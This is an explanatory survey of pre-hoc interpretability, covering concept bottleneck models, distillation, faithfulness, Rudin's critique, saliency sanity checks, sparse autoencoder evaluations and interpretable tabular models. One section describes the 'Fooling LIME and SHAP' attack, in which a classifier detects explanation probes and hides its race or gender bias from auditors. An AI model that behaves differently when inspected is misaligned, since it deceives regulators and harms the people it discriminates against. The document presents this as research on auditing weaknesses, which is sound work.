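# Pre-hoc interpretability through dataset summaries, concept-based models and distillation

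## What counts as interpretability before or during training

Pre-hoc interpretability is the part of explainable artificial intelligence that tries to make a machine-learning model understandable before or during its training. Engineers usually train a model to be accurate first, then apply a separate method if someone asks why it gave a particular answer. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, classify most of the field's techniques as this kind of after-the-fact method. Inherently interpretable models, which don't need such methods, are still in regular use. Of the 43 researchers and practitioners who answered a small survey in *Position* (2026), 18 worked with these models, and nine of those used nothing else.

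A model here is a function with adjustable numbers. During training, a program runs the function on many examples and adjusts the numbers until the outputs are mostly right. If there are only a few numbers, a person can understand the model by reading them. For example, a linear model of house prices multiplies floor area by one weight and age by another, and those weights explain its predictions (though this reading is unreliable when the inputs are strongly correlated, as floor area and number of rooms are). A neural network that classifies images has millions of such numbers in many layers, and a person can read them all without understanding how it classifies an image.

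An opaque model is one whose computation a person cannot follow, even with full access to it. The more familiar term "black box" covers both proprietary models and models that are too complicated to understand. *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains* (Sokol and Vogt, 2023) separates the two. A lender's secret ten-line scorecard is a black box only in the proprietary sense, and publishing it would let people understand it. Complexity is a matter of degree and depends on the reader. A decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of questions, is easy to read with ten branches but too large to grasp as a whole with ten thousand, although a reader can still follow the route a single case takes. Even a short weighted sum is hard to interpret if the quantities in it are embeddings, the unnamed numbers in which another network encodes its input.

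The differences between the approaches are easiest to see on a small task, such as classifying a photograph of a sparrow as one of two species, Le Conte's or Savannah. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) trained a model to do this on photographs from CUB, a standard collection of bird images labelled with species and visible attributes.

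### Explaining the classifier afterwards

Suppose an ordinary neural network classifier has just labelled a photograph "Savannah". A post-hoc explanation is an account of the model's behaviour produced after training, by a method that leaves the model unchanged. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes methods that analyse the model's behaviour from methods that inspect its internals.

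LIME uses only the network's inputs and outputs. It blanks out patches of the photograph in many combinations, records the network's output for each altered copy and fits a simple weighted sum to those outputs. The weights rank the patches for this one photograph. SHAP makes similar alterations, but divides the network's score among the parts of the input using a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff. A saliency map needs the network's gradients, and colours each pixel according to how much a tiny change there would affect the score.

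Researchers use probes and sparse autoencoders to study a network's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes in turning a photograph into a label. A probe is a small separate classifier that takes the activations as input and is trained to detect some property, such as a striped chest. If it succeeds, the activations carry information about stripes. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. Researchers then try to name the features.

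For a photo of a sparrow, LIME, SHAP or a saliency map produces a heat map, perhaps with a bright patch over the bird's chest. The patch shows where the network reacted, but the viewer has to guess whether it reacted to stripes, a warm colour or a grass stem in front of the feathers. There are still good reasons to use post-hoc methods. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, point out that these methods cannot harm a model's performance, and that they can still explain a decision the model has already made when a court asks about it.

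### What a user can have earlier

Bogani and colleagues used a concept bottleneck model instead of an ordinary network. It first predicts named concepts from the photograph and then predicts the species from those concepts. A concept is a property that a person can recognise and name, such as "striped chest", tied to a variable that the model computes. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a technical report from the developer Guide Labs, define a concept as a model variable that takes part in producing the output, paired with a natural-language description of what the variable represents. Both parts are necessary because a description without a variable doesn't correspond to anything the model computes, and opaque networks already have many variables that nobody has named.

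The sparrow model uses six concepts, three that point to one species and three that point to the other: a warm-coloured eyebrow, a warm-coloured chest, plain sides, a crested head, a white throat and a striped chest. It predicts the species from a weighted sum of the six. The model is right on 81.4% of test photographs, and the user can see which concepts it has detected. In one example that Bogani and colleagues illustrate, the model misses a striped chest and names the wrong species. The user switches "striped chest" on, and the model recomputes its output from the corrected list and names the right species. Researchers call such a manual change an intervention. A heat map does not let the user make a comparable change.

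A dataset summary comes even earlier, before there is any classifier. For the sparrows, it might give the number of photographs of each species, a few prototypes (photographs typical of the collection) and a few criticisms (photographs that the prototypes represent badly, such as a bird seen from behind). It might also record how the photographs were labelled. The makers of CUB assigned visual attributes to each species without checking them against individual photographs, so a sparrow seen from behind can be labelled "striped breast" even though its breast isn't visible. Bogani and colleagues noticed this and checked by hand the photographs they showed to people. Anyone who has read such a summary knows, before seeing any predictions, to distrust a stripe detector trained on the raw labels.

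Distillation means training one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. For example, engineers could run a large, accurate network over thousands of sparrow photographs, record the species it predicts, and fit a small decision tree to those answers. The tree needs inputs that have names, such as the six visible marks, because a tree that branches on the brightness of single pixels would be as unreadable as the network. The user can then follow a short series of questions about the bird to a species. The tree can replace the network, or it can serve only to explain the network, in which case it is called a surrogate. In both cases, the tree's fidelity is the share of photographs on which it agrees with the network.

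### Pre-hoc, ante-hoc, intrinsic

The term "pre-hoc" is less settled than "post-hoc". Broadly, it covers any work before or during training that gives an understanding of the data or the model. Vonderhaar, Couder and colleagues (2026) use it in roughly this way in *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance*, where post-hoc methods apply only after training. Under this definition, even record-keeping could count as pre-hoc interpretability. For example, Vonderhaar and colleagues saved the training and test data, the cleaning steps and the fitted line for a simple linear regression, then rebuilt the same line from those records in a spreadsheet.

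Some teaching on explainable AI treats work on data as a separate stage. Pastor's university course slides, *Pre-modeling Explainability*, list three activities that come before building a model: exploring the data, documenting it, and choosing or constructing features (input variables) that people understand, for example by converting ages in years into "young", "adult" or "senior". Which features are understandable can depend on the user. Zewe (2022), in *Building explainability into the components of machine-learning models*, describes how MIT researchers worked with intensive-care clinicians on a model of complications after heart surgery. The clinicians could not tell how the model's heart-rate trend was calculated from the readings, and wanted to relate it to the original values. A group of learning scientists, by contrast, preferred a single aggregate called "participation" to a count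 of each student's forum posts.

"Pre hoc" also has a narrower technical meaning, which refers to a single training method. Engineers first fit an interpretable model, then train an opaque model to make the predictions, with a penalty when its outputs differ from the interpretable model's.

When discussing models rather than data, the literature more often uses the terms "ante-hoc", "intrinsic", "inherent" or "by design". *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (2020) reserves "ante-hoc" for interpretability that is part of a model from the start of its creation. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) uses "intrinsic" for interpretability that concerns a model's design and "post-hoc" for interpretability that concerns the analysis of an existing model. Neither definition requires the model to be small,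 and *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) states explicitly that an ante-hoc model can be a complex network. Some authors call every ante-hoc model "inherently interpretable". Mumuni and Mumuni prefer to limit the term to models such as linear models and decision trees, which are readable without special effort. They don't apply it to concept bottlenecks, because their designers had to add something to make them interpretable.

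Sokol and Vogt find that authors use "post-hoc" fairly consistently but use "ante-hoc" for several incompatible things. They also question whether timing is the right guide, since they think where an explanation gets its information matters much more than when it is produced. For example, if a decision tree is too large to read, then after training an algorithm can extract the one rule that decided a given case. This explanation is post-hoc by timing, but it is true of the tree because it comes entirely from the tree. A rule taken from a separate surrogate model is not guaranteed to be true of the model it is meant to explain.

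### Whether the readable part does the work

Gao and colleagues propose a test based on a similar idea. They call a method intrinsic if the model computes its output through the method's interpretable parts, so that changing those parts directly changes the output.

The sparrow model shows what this involves. Write *x* for the photograph, *g* for the part of the model that turns it into concept values *c*, and *f* for the part that turns concept values into a species *y*. Then

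*y* = *f*(*g*(*x*)).

The model predicts the species *y* from the photograph *x* only through the concepts *c* = *g*(*x*), so if a researcher replaces *c* with a corrected list *c′*, the model returns *f*(*c′*). Correcting one concept may not change the predicted species, but it changes the score of every species for which that concept has a nonzero weight. An ordinary network with a probe computes activations *h* from the photograph and predicts the species from *h*. The probe also takes *h* as input, but the network doesn't use the probe's output, so changing what the probe outputs for stripes doesn't change the predicted species.

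Distillation is a harder case because the answer depends on what happens to the teacher. If the large network stays in service and the decision tree only accompanies it, changing the tree would not change the label of any bird, so the tree fails the test. If the tree replaces the network, the same tree passes. For example, a tree with 95% fidelity disagrees with the network on 5% of photographs. While the tree is a surrogate, the user reads reasons for a label that the network did not give on those photographs. Once the tree has replaced the network, its reasons always explain the label the user receives, and the 5% only raises the question of which model labelled those birds correctly. The student must also be readable. Engineers often distil a large network into a smaller one to save computation, and the smaller network may be just as opaque.

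Like the surrogate, the narrow "pre hoc" recipe fails because its readable model does not help compute the opaque model's predictions, even though it exists before the opaque model and guides that model's training.

A model can also qualify when its readable part is added to an already trained network. For their sparrow model, Bogani and colleagues took an existing neural encoder and froze it so that its parameters could not change. They then added one small classifier for each of six concepts, and a logistic regression (a weighted sum converted into a probability) to predict the species from those concepts. The model qualifies because every species prediction it makes runs through the six concepts, but it qualifies only as a new classifier. If the original network had its own species output, the concepts would not explain that output. They also do not explain how the frozen encoder recognises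 a striped chest, which remains as opaque as before. Madsen and colleagues objected to the name "white-box model" in their 2021 survey because often only part of such a model is transparent.

Sparse autoencoders are usually classed as post-hoc, but they are closer to pre-hoc methods than that label suggests, because researchers can change one feature, write the result back into the network and see the output change. However, the network normally computes with its original activations, which the autoencoder only approximates, as Gao and colleagues note. Permanently inserting the autoencoder would create a different network with somewhat different outputs. That network could qualify as pre-hoc interpretable, provided that its features mean what their names suggest.

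A dataset summary is not on any such path. Deleting a prototype from the summary of the sparrow photographs does not change any classifier's output. Retraining after deleting photographs from the dataset produces a new model and leaves the first one's computation unchanged. The summary is meant to explain the data, not a model. *GFGE* (2026) defines the two kinds of interpretability separately. The interpretability of data is the degree to which an observer can give meaning to the input features, their measurements and their constraints, while the interpretability of a model concerns its structures and mechanisms. A summary is therefore pre-hoc in the broad sense but not intrinsic in any sense. It can lead a reader to suspect that a classifier will confuse back views, but confirming this requires examining the classifier.

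Passing the test shows only limited interpretability. Readable input features pass because changing a patient's age group changes the prediction, but everything downstream of the age group may still be opaque. Gao and colleagues also classify hybrid models with a side channel as intrinsic. A side channel carries information to the output without going through the named concepts. Switching a concept in such a model changes the output, but the change may be very small if the output depends mostly on the side channel, and a yes-or-no test does not measure its size.

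Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs, who are arguing for their own way of building models, treat being on the path, which they call "nativeness", as only one of five conditions. An explanation must also predict the effect of an intervention before anyone carries it out, training must have prepared the model for that kind of intervention, and the description of each variable must be accurate. Finally, the named variables must account for a stated minimum share of the prediction, and the unexplained remainder must be reported openly. In their example of a failure, a variable labelled "sports" also carries hidden information about gender. The variable is on the path, and intervening on it has exactly the effect the arithmetic predicts, but the person who switches it off wrongly believes that they have removed only information about sports.

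## Faithfulness, and the case against explaining afterwards

The main argument for securing interpretability early is that an explanation added later may not be faithful to the model. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it describes what produced the model's output. Faithfulness differs from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation, and from fidelity, which is only about whether outputs match.

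### Convincing people, matching outputs and being true

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, describe a classifier with an attached text generator trained on explanations written by people. The generator's explanations will sound plausible, but nothing connects them to the classifier's computation. If a judge mistook such an explanation for the real basis of a prediction about reoffending, it might do more harm than having no explanation. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats plausibility as an aim of whoever gives the explanation, and calls pursuing it an ethical issue.

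An unfaithful explanation can help its users. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights parts of a model's input text. It highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users would be more inclined to accept an output with sensible-looking highlights, so they would make better decisions with the system than without it, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. Better decisions are therefore not evidence of faithfulness. Human ratings of an explanation are not evidence either, because anyone who could tell whether it matched the model would already understand the model.

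Fidelity is easier to measure, but a surrogate can have perfect fidelity and still be wrong about how the model works. Suppose that a dataset has two input features, *x*₁ and *x*₂, which are always equal, and consider three models:

*f*(*x*) = *x*₁,  *g*(*x*) = *x*₂,  *h*(*x*) = (*x*₁ + *x*₂)/2.

All three models agree on every example in the data, and at the input (1, 1) they all output 1. If a researcher then sets *x*₁ to 0, *f* outputs 0, *g* still outputs 1 and *h* outputs 0.5. If *g* were the deployed model and *f* its surrogate, the surrogate would have a fidelity of 100% but would attribute every output to a feature that *g* does not use. More data of the same kind would never reveal the mistake. The intervention does reveal it, but it requires running the models at (0, 1), an input that never occurs.

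That difference matters if *x*₁ and *x*₂ later diverge, or if the law forbids using one of them. It also undermines a common way of testing explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way, which is false of *f*, *g* and *h* on the available data. Other tests delete the words an explanation ranks highest to see whether the decision changes, which assumes that parts of an input contribute independently. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, because tests based on different assumptions can give different results.

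### Rudin's argument

The best-known case against post-hoc explanation comes from Cynthia Rudin of Duke University, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She says the word "explanation" most often refers to a second model that is supposed to reproduce most of a black box's behaviour. This second model has to be simpler than the original, or nobody could read it. But if it matched the original everywhere, engineers could use it instead. So as long as the original is still needed, the explanation must be wrong somewhere.

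Rudin gives the example of an explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time and is therefore wrong 10% of the time. A person facing a particular decision doesn't know whether the explanation is right in that case, so Rudin argues that they can't trust the explanation and therefore can't trust the black box. This matters more when a mistake would do more harm. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) contrasts low-stakes uses such as online advertising with high-stakes decisions, in which even one false positive or false negative could be too many. Rudin concludes that people should make high-stakes decisions with models that are interpretable from the start, and she argues separately that such models need not be less accurate.

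Rudin also has an argument that would hold even if the two models never disagreed. COMPAS is a proprietary score that American courts use in decisions about bail and parole. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that its model depended on race, and alleged that COMPAS did too. Rudin objects that age and criminal history both correlate with race in the data, so a surrogate could predict the scores well from race even if COMPAS used only age and criminal history. She doesn't claim to know how COMPAS works, only that ProPublica's model could not establish whether it depends on race. This is the same problem as with *f* and *g* above, except that the features are correlated instead of identical.

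### How far the argument reaches

The premise that an explanation is a second model fits LIME and surrogate trees, but some post-hoc methods don't imitate the original model. A gradient, for example, is the rate at which the output changes with a tiny change in each input. For the model *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, it is exactly (*w*₁, *w*₂). Errors arise when people mistake the gradient for another quantity, such as the effect of removing an input. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of *x* and 1. At *x* = 2, the output is 1 and the gradient is 0, because a tiny change in *x* has no effect. Yet setting *x* to 0 lowers the output by 1. A method called integrated gradients recovers this effect by averaging the gradient along the path from 0 to 2 and multiplying by the distance, which gives 0.5 × 2 = 1.

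Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs point out that users usually want to know the effect of removing or substantially changing something. A gradient predicts this effect well only if the model is close to linear over that range, and ordinary training does not encourage such linearity. Part of Rudin's remedy for such mismatches is to call many of these results "summary statistics" or "trends" rather than explanations.

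The claim that a user can't tell whether an explanation is wrong in the case at hand is too strong for surrogates, because the user can run both models on that case and compare the outputs. In Rudin's example, this would identify the 10% of cases in which the explanation predicts the wrong output, and the user could discard the explanation in those cases. But the comparison can't show whether the surrogate used the same features as the original model in the other 90%. The COMPAS example therefore supports her case better than the 90% figure does.

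Jacovi and Goldberg agree that an explanation simpler than the model must be wrong on some inputs. But they conclude that "faithful or not" is a poor standard, because a critic can always find a counterexample. They want researchers to measure how faithful a method is for a given task or region of inputs. A method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for answering questions. This approach is reasonable for someone debugging a model, who can tolerate a known error rate, but less useful to a defendant, who needs to know about one decision.

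Some recent post-hoc methods include a way to measure their own error. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) trains an assistant to predict the behaviour of a language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, from its activations. The assistant's encoder compresses the activations at each token (a word or piece of a word) into 16 active concepts from a dictionary of 32,768. Its decoder, a copy of the same language model with a small trained addition, receives only those concepts and a question, such as whether the model assumes the user is a woman. Researchers can compare the answers with what the model does. On user attributes left out of the question-answering training, the decoder eventually did about as well as a similar one that read the uncompressed activations.

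This answers the complaint that nobody can check post-hoc explanations, but predicting behaviour correctly still only shows fidelity. The decoder might find information in the activations that the language model doesn't use. For example, when the model refuses a harmful request, it typically gives the user's safety as its reason, while the decoder gives legal liability. Concepts related to liability are active in those cases, but they may not have caused the refusal. The concepts' names can also be imprecise. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, the model assumed the user was male, and the relevant concepts had descriptions referring to the names "Jeff" and "Luis".

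Another, more practical reply is that institutions already use opaque models and have to account for their decisions. Madsen and colleagues, in their 2021 survey of post-hoc methods, add that banking regulation already involves assessing models after they are built, and that companies rarely design an interpretable model for each task because it is difficult. This is a good reason to keep developing post-hoc methods, but it doesn't make any particular explanation true. Madsen and colleagues also treat validation as essential.

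The best post-hoc evidence comes from interventions inside the network. A researcher changes one internal component, runs the rest of the network and records how the output changes. This measures the effect directly, without needing a second model to estimate it. Gao and colleagues accept that such experiments are locally more faithful than surrogates or statistical attributions, but caution that the results concern many small components and are hard to combine into an account of the whole model. An intervention can also put the network into a state that never arises in normal use, as setting *x*₁ to 0 did in the toy case.

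### What experiments have found

Rudin's argument shows that post-hoc explanations can be unfaithful. The first influential experiments to test whether popular methods actually produce unfaithful explanations date from 2018 to 2022.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether saliency maps depend on the model they are supposed to explain. They replaced the learned weights of trained image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the map at each stage with the original. In a second test, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it was more than 95% accurate on the shuffled data. Such a network has memorised its examples and does no better than chance on new ones, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

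Plain gradients passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which uses gradients at the network's last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, failed. Its maps stayed the same however many layers Adebayo and colleagues randomised, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that involves no trained model. The result for integrated gradients depended on how the maps were compared. The outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomised, but the correlation between the old and new maps fell to about zero when the comparison included whether each pixel counted for or against the label. A person judging by eye could therefore have mistaken a randomised network's map for a genuine explanation.

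These tests are easy to pass. A program that drew random blotches would pass if it used the network's weights as its random seed. Even a map that depends on the model may omit what the user needs. Rudin shows a photograph of a husky for which the map supporting "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the map supporting "transverse flute". Researchers have since applied the tests to new methods. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) reports that its post-hoc maps change markedly as the weights become random, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports the same for a vision model built to be interpretable.

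LIME and SHAP have a different weakness, which comes from the altered inputs they create. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, noticed that these inputs look unlike real data, so a dishonest developer can detect them and have the model behave differently on them. Their deceptive classifier *e* combines a biased classifier *f* with a harmless one, *ψ*:

*e*(*x*) = *f*(*x*) if *x* looks like real data, and *ψ*(*x*) otherwise.

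Slack and colleagues built such classifiers for three datasets, covering 6,172 defendants with COMPAS scores, 1,994 American communities with crime rates, and 1,000 German loan applicants. The biased part used only race in the first two datasets and only gender in the third. The harmless part used features such as an invented one uncorrelated with race. To tell real inputs from altered ones, they trained a random forest, a standard classifier that combines many decision trees, on examples of both. The resulting model discriminates against real people but gives harmless predictions when tested with LIME or SHAP. They report that standard versions of the two methods did not identify race or gender as important for any test case.

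The attack shows that a regulator can't rely on LIME and SHAP to clear a model supplied by an interested party. It requires someone who intends to deceive, so it doesn't show that these methods mislead people about ordinary models. In *SHLIME* (2025), researchers were still looking for ways to foil the attack. Models built without intent to deceive have a milder version of the problem. If training never included photographs with blanked-out patches, a network's output on such a photograph is partly arbitrary, and LIME's weights will reflect that.

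Users also find that these tools contradict one another. In interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna et al., 2022), 84% of data scientists said they met conflicting explanations in their daily work. Two methods can disagree without either being wrong. If a model outputs the smaller of *x* and 1, and *x* is above 1, the gradient is 0 but setting *x* to 0 lowers the output by 1, and both figures are correct. But when one method ranks income first and another ranks age first, a data scientist often has no principled way to choose between them. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model itself so that the methods agree more, and treating explanations as one signal among several. The training would remove the contradiction, but it wouldn't guarantee that the explanations are correct.

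More recent doubts concern sparse autoencoders, which researchers introduced partly to get beyond heat maps. The hope is that the features an autoencoder learns are the ones the network uses. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, first tested this on artificial data whose true features they knew. They created 3,200 features, combined about 20 at a time into lists of 100 numbers, and trained four types of autoencoder to recover them. When some features were much more common than others, as in real networks, all four types reproduced the data fairly well, explaining 71% of its variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all of them the most common ones. The fourth recovered 43%.

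Nobody has a list of the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained autoencoders with versions whose training was restricted. An autoencoder's encoder determines when each feature is active, and its decoder gives each feature a direction in the network's activations. One restricted version kept the decoder's directions fixed at random values, and another kept the encoder's weights fixed at random values. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, training could adjust the decoder's random directions but had to keep them close to where they started. If the usual scores measured the discovery of real features, the fully trained autoencoders should have scored much higher.

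The soft-frozen version came very close, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, which measures how well a language model can predict from a feature's description when the feature will be active. It scored 0.69 against 0.72 on detecting concepts such as sentiment with a single feature, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. In the causal editing test, researchers alter features so that the model answers that Paris is in Japan, for example, without changing its other answers about Paris.

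The directions in this version were only partly random, however. Each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, so a direction of length 1 could still have a component of length up to 0.6 chosen by training, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. The encoder was also trained. Versions with fully random parts did worse on most measures. With a fixed decoder, one type of autoencoder accounted for 58% of the variance in the activations, compared with 85% after full training, and another scored about 0.6 on causal editing. The experiment is strong evidence that high scores don't guarantee real features, but weaker evidence that the features are arbitrary. Korznikov and colleagues call it a critique of evaluation methods, not a verdict on sparse autoencoders.

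### Five conditions for a faithful explanation

Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs, including last author Julius Adebayo, who also led the 2018 saliency tests, trace these failures to a common cause. Engineers train ordinary models only to predict, so nothing in training makes their parts nameable or their responses to missing inputs meaningful. Post-hoc methods have to assume a structure that nobody built in. Guide Labs has an interest in a standard that favours its own models, such as Steerling-8B, but the standard is useful because it separates requirements that the word "faithful" combines.

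It applies to a particular kind of explanation and a particular set of interventions, not to a model as a whole. Besides nativeness, the conditions listed earlier are agreement (predicting an intervention's effect), validity (training for that kind of intervention), interpretation (accurate descriptions) and coverage (a minimum share of the prediction). Agreement has an exact form. If Δ is the observed change in a logit (the score for a possible output) and Δ̂ is the change that the explanation implies, then

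|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ *ξ*

for some stated tolerance *ξ*.

An explanation of the toy model *h*(*x*) = (*x*₁ + *x*₂)/2 can have some of these properties and lack others. The model computes its output from both features, so an explanation that lists their weights has nativeness. The weights imply that setting *x*₁ to 0 at (1, 1) will lower the output by 0.5, which it does, so agreement is exact. Validity fails because this change produces (0, 1), and no training example looked like that. Interpretation would fail if someone had mislabelled the column for *x*₁, and an explanation that mentioned only *x*₁ would cover half of the prediction at (1, 1).

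Engineers could repair validity by blanking out one random feature at a time during training and still requiring the right output. But each of the three toy models gives the wrong output for at least one missing feature, so the repair would produce a different model. The most persuasive argument for acting early is that a post-hoc method, by definition, leaves the model unchanged, so it can't prepare the model for the tests people will later run on it.

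Architecture can guarantee only some of the conditions. In the additive design that Guide Labs uses, the logit for an output *y* is a sum of one contribution *φ* from each concept *c* and a residual *ρ*:

logit(*y*) = Σ *φ*_c(*y*) + *ρ*(*y*).

Removing one concept from this sum lowers the logit by exactly that concept's contribution. Nativeness and agreement therefore follow from the design, at least for edits made at this point in the network. The other conditions depend on training and later checks.

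| Condition | What provides it | What someone must still test |
|---|---|---|
| Nativeness | An architecture that routes predictions through the named variables | Nothing, once the design is known |
| Agreement | An architecture that adds up the contributions | Predicted against observed changes, in any design that isn't additive |
| Validity | Training that includes blanked-out inputs | Whether edits to concepts stay within the range of values the model normally produces |
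| Interpretation | Training data labelled with concepts, and a penalty for departing from the labels | Whether people recognise the same concept from the evidence |
| Coverage | Penalties that keep the residual small | The share of the prediction that the concepts carry |

Post-hoc methods can meet some of these conditions too. A researcher can intervene on an opaque network's activations, which are certainly part of its computation, and compare the predicted and observed effects. Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs concede that each post-hoc method can succeed in principle, but they object that ordinary training doesn't guarantee it.

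Calling a model interpretable by design does not guarantee all five either. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that "inherently interpretable" is a claim to verify, using the same tests that researchers apply to post-hoc methods. Their example is attention, the mechanism by which many language models weight the words in their input. Some researchers treated these weights as a built-in explanation until others published evidence against this view.

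*Interpretable by Design* (Chattopadhyay, Slocum and colleagues, 2022) makes a more careful claim of this kind. Its model predicts a bird's species from the answers to a short series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the belly is yellow. The paper describes the explanations as guaranteed to be faithful, but the guarantee covers only the step from the answers to the species. If a trained network supplies the answers, someone still has to check that its "yes" to the yellow-belly question depends on the belly.

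## Whether a readable model must be less accurate

Rudin advises using interpretable models for high-stakes decisions and argues that doing so often doesn't reduce accuracy. *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing* (Laub, Pho and Wong, 2025) describes the opposite view, that improving a model's predictions makes it less interpretable, as a common belief in machine learning. Most of the evidence on this question comes from tabular data, which has a row for each case and a column for each named feature, as in a file of loan applications.

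### Models that people can read directly

Suppose a bank wants to predict whether applicants will default on a loan. A sparse decision tree does this with a few questions, and each path through them ends in a leaf that holds a prediction. A rule list is a tree with a single main path, such as "if the applicant has missed more than two payments, predict default; otherwise, if debts exceed 40% of income, predict default; otherwise, predict repayment." A scoring system is a linear model with a few features and small whole-number weights. It might give two points for more than two missed payments, one point for debts above 40% of income and minus one for an account over ten years old. An applicant to whom all three apply scores two, and a clerk can look up the risk for that score.

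Most programs build decision trees greedily. They choose the question that most improves the predictions, then repeat this within each branch and never reconsider an earlier choice. This can produce a poor tree. For example, if a lamp is on exactly when an odd number of three switches are up, no single switch helps predict its state. A greedy program therefore has no basis for choosing its first question, although a tree with eight leaves would always be right. Programs such as GOSDT (Generalized Optimal Sparse Decision Trees) instead search for the tree with the best overall balance of error and size, using mathematical bounds to rule out whole groups of trees without testing each one.

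An additive model gives every feature its own curve and adds up the results. With interactions between pairs of features, its formula is

*F*(*x*) = *f*₀ + Σ *f*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ) + Σ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ).

Here *f*₀ is a constant, *f*ᵢ is the curve for feature *i*, and *f*ᵢⱼ is a grid of values for features *i* and *j* together. Gao and colleagues date the version without pairs to 1986 and the version with pairs to 2013. The curves can have any shape, so the model can represent a risk that falls until middle age and then rises, which a single weight can't. The model still can't represent the lamp, because the lamp depends on all three switches at once.

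Explainable boosting machines (EBMs), developed at Microsoft Research, are additive models that borrow their training method from boosted trees. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) describes ordinary boosting as training trees in sequence, each to correct the errors of the earlier ones, and adding up their outputs. An EBM's training program starts with a constant, fits a tiny tree to the remaining errors using only the first feature, and adds a small fraction of that tree's output to the model. It repeats this step for each of the other features, then cycles through all the features again, often thousands of times. Because each tree uses only one feature, the program can add all the trees for that feature together into one curve. Ordinary boosted trees can't be combined this way, because a single tree may branch on several features. The program then holds the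 curves fixed, estimates which pairs of features would most reduce the remaining errors, and fits a grid for each of the best pairs.

The following figures are invented, but they show how an EBM would compute one applicant's risk of default.

| Term | Applicant's value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Constant *f*₀ | – | −2.0 |
| Missed payments | 3 | +0.9 |
| Debts as a share of income | 45% | +0.4 |
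| Age of oldest account | 12 years | −0.5 |
| Missed payments and debts together | 3 and 45% | +0.2 |
| Total | | −1.0 |

The total is on a logarithmic scale, and the formula 1/(1 + *e*^1.0) converts it into a probability of about 27%. For an otherwise identical applicant with no missed payments, the curve might give −0.4 instead of +0.9 and the grid −0.1 instead of +0.2. The total would then be −2.6 and the probability about 7%. These sums are the model's whole computation, so the table explains its prediction exactly. The table doesn't show that paying on time would have made this person less likely to default, because the model has only learned which features correlate with default.

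A person may be able to read each part of a model without being able to work through all of it. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) classes small trees as models a person can simulate, and EBMs as models a person can examine part by part. An EBM with 30 features has 30 curves and could have up to 435 grids. Neural additive models, described in *Beyond Black-Box Predictions* (2025), have the same structure but use a small neural network for each curve. The networks are opaque, but each has only one input, so anyone can plot its output.

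### Measuring the accuracy cost

The accuracy cost of interpretability is the gap between the best interpretable model and the best unrestricted model when both have the same data, the same features and the same tuning effort. If *L* is a model's error on new data, then

cost = *L*(best interpretable model) − *L*(best unrestricted model).

With unlimited data, the best unrestricted model would be at least as accurate as the best interpretable one, because the unrestricted models include the interpretable ones. With a limited sample, the interpretable model can be more accurate, because a flexible model may learn accidents of the sample. Laub and colleagues generated two sets of 50,000 artificial insurance claims from a formula that contained only one-feature and two-feature terms. Their own neural additive model had the lowest squared error on both sets, ahead of boosted trees and an ordinary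 neural network, and an EBM also did well. As they point out, the formula had exactly the structure that additive models assume, but real claims may not have that structure.

Tuning means trying many settings of a training program and keeping the ones that work best on held-out data. If only one of the models being compared is tuned, the measured difference in accuracy is meaningless. Suppose an EBM is right in 81% of cases, and boosted trees are right in 80% with default settings and 84% after tuning. A comparison with the default trees would suggest that the interpretable model loses no accuracy, when it is actually three percentage points less accurate than the tuned trees. Mistakes of this kind also distort comparisons among interpretable models. The paper that introduced IGANN, a neural additive model, reported that it could beat EBMs, but Billa and colleagues found that EBMs often outperformed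 it. They attribute the difference to the earlier paper's settings, which allowed the EBM no interactions.

Poor features can create an accuracy gap too. If default depends on the ratio of debt to income, but the data has only separate columns for debt and income, boosted trees can approximate the ratio in many small steps, while a tree with five leaves can't. Adding a column for the ratio might close the gap. Poor features can also hide a gap. If engineers reduce each photograph of a sparrow to six yes-or-no features, a short tree may do as well as a neural network given the same six features, but a network given the whole photograph might do much better than both.

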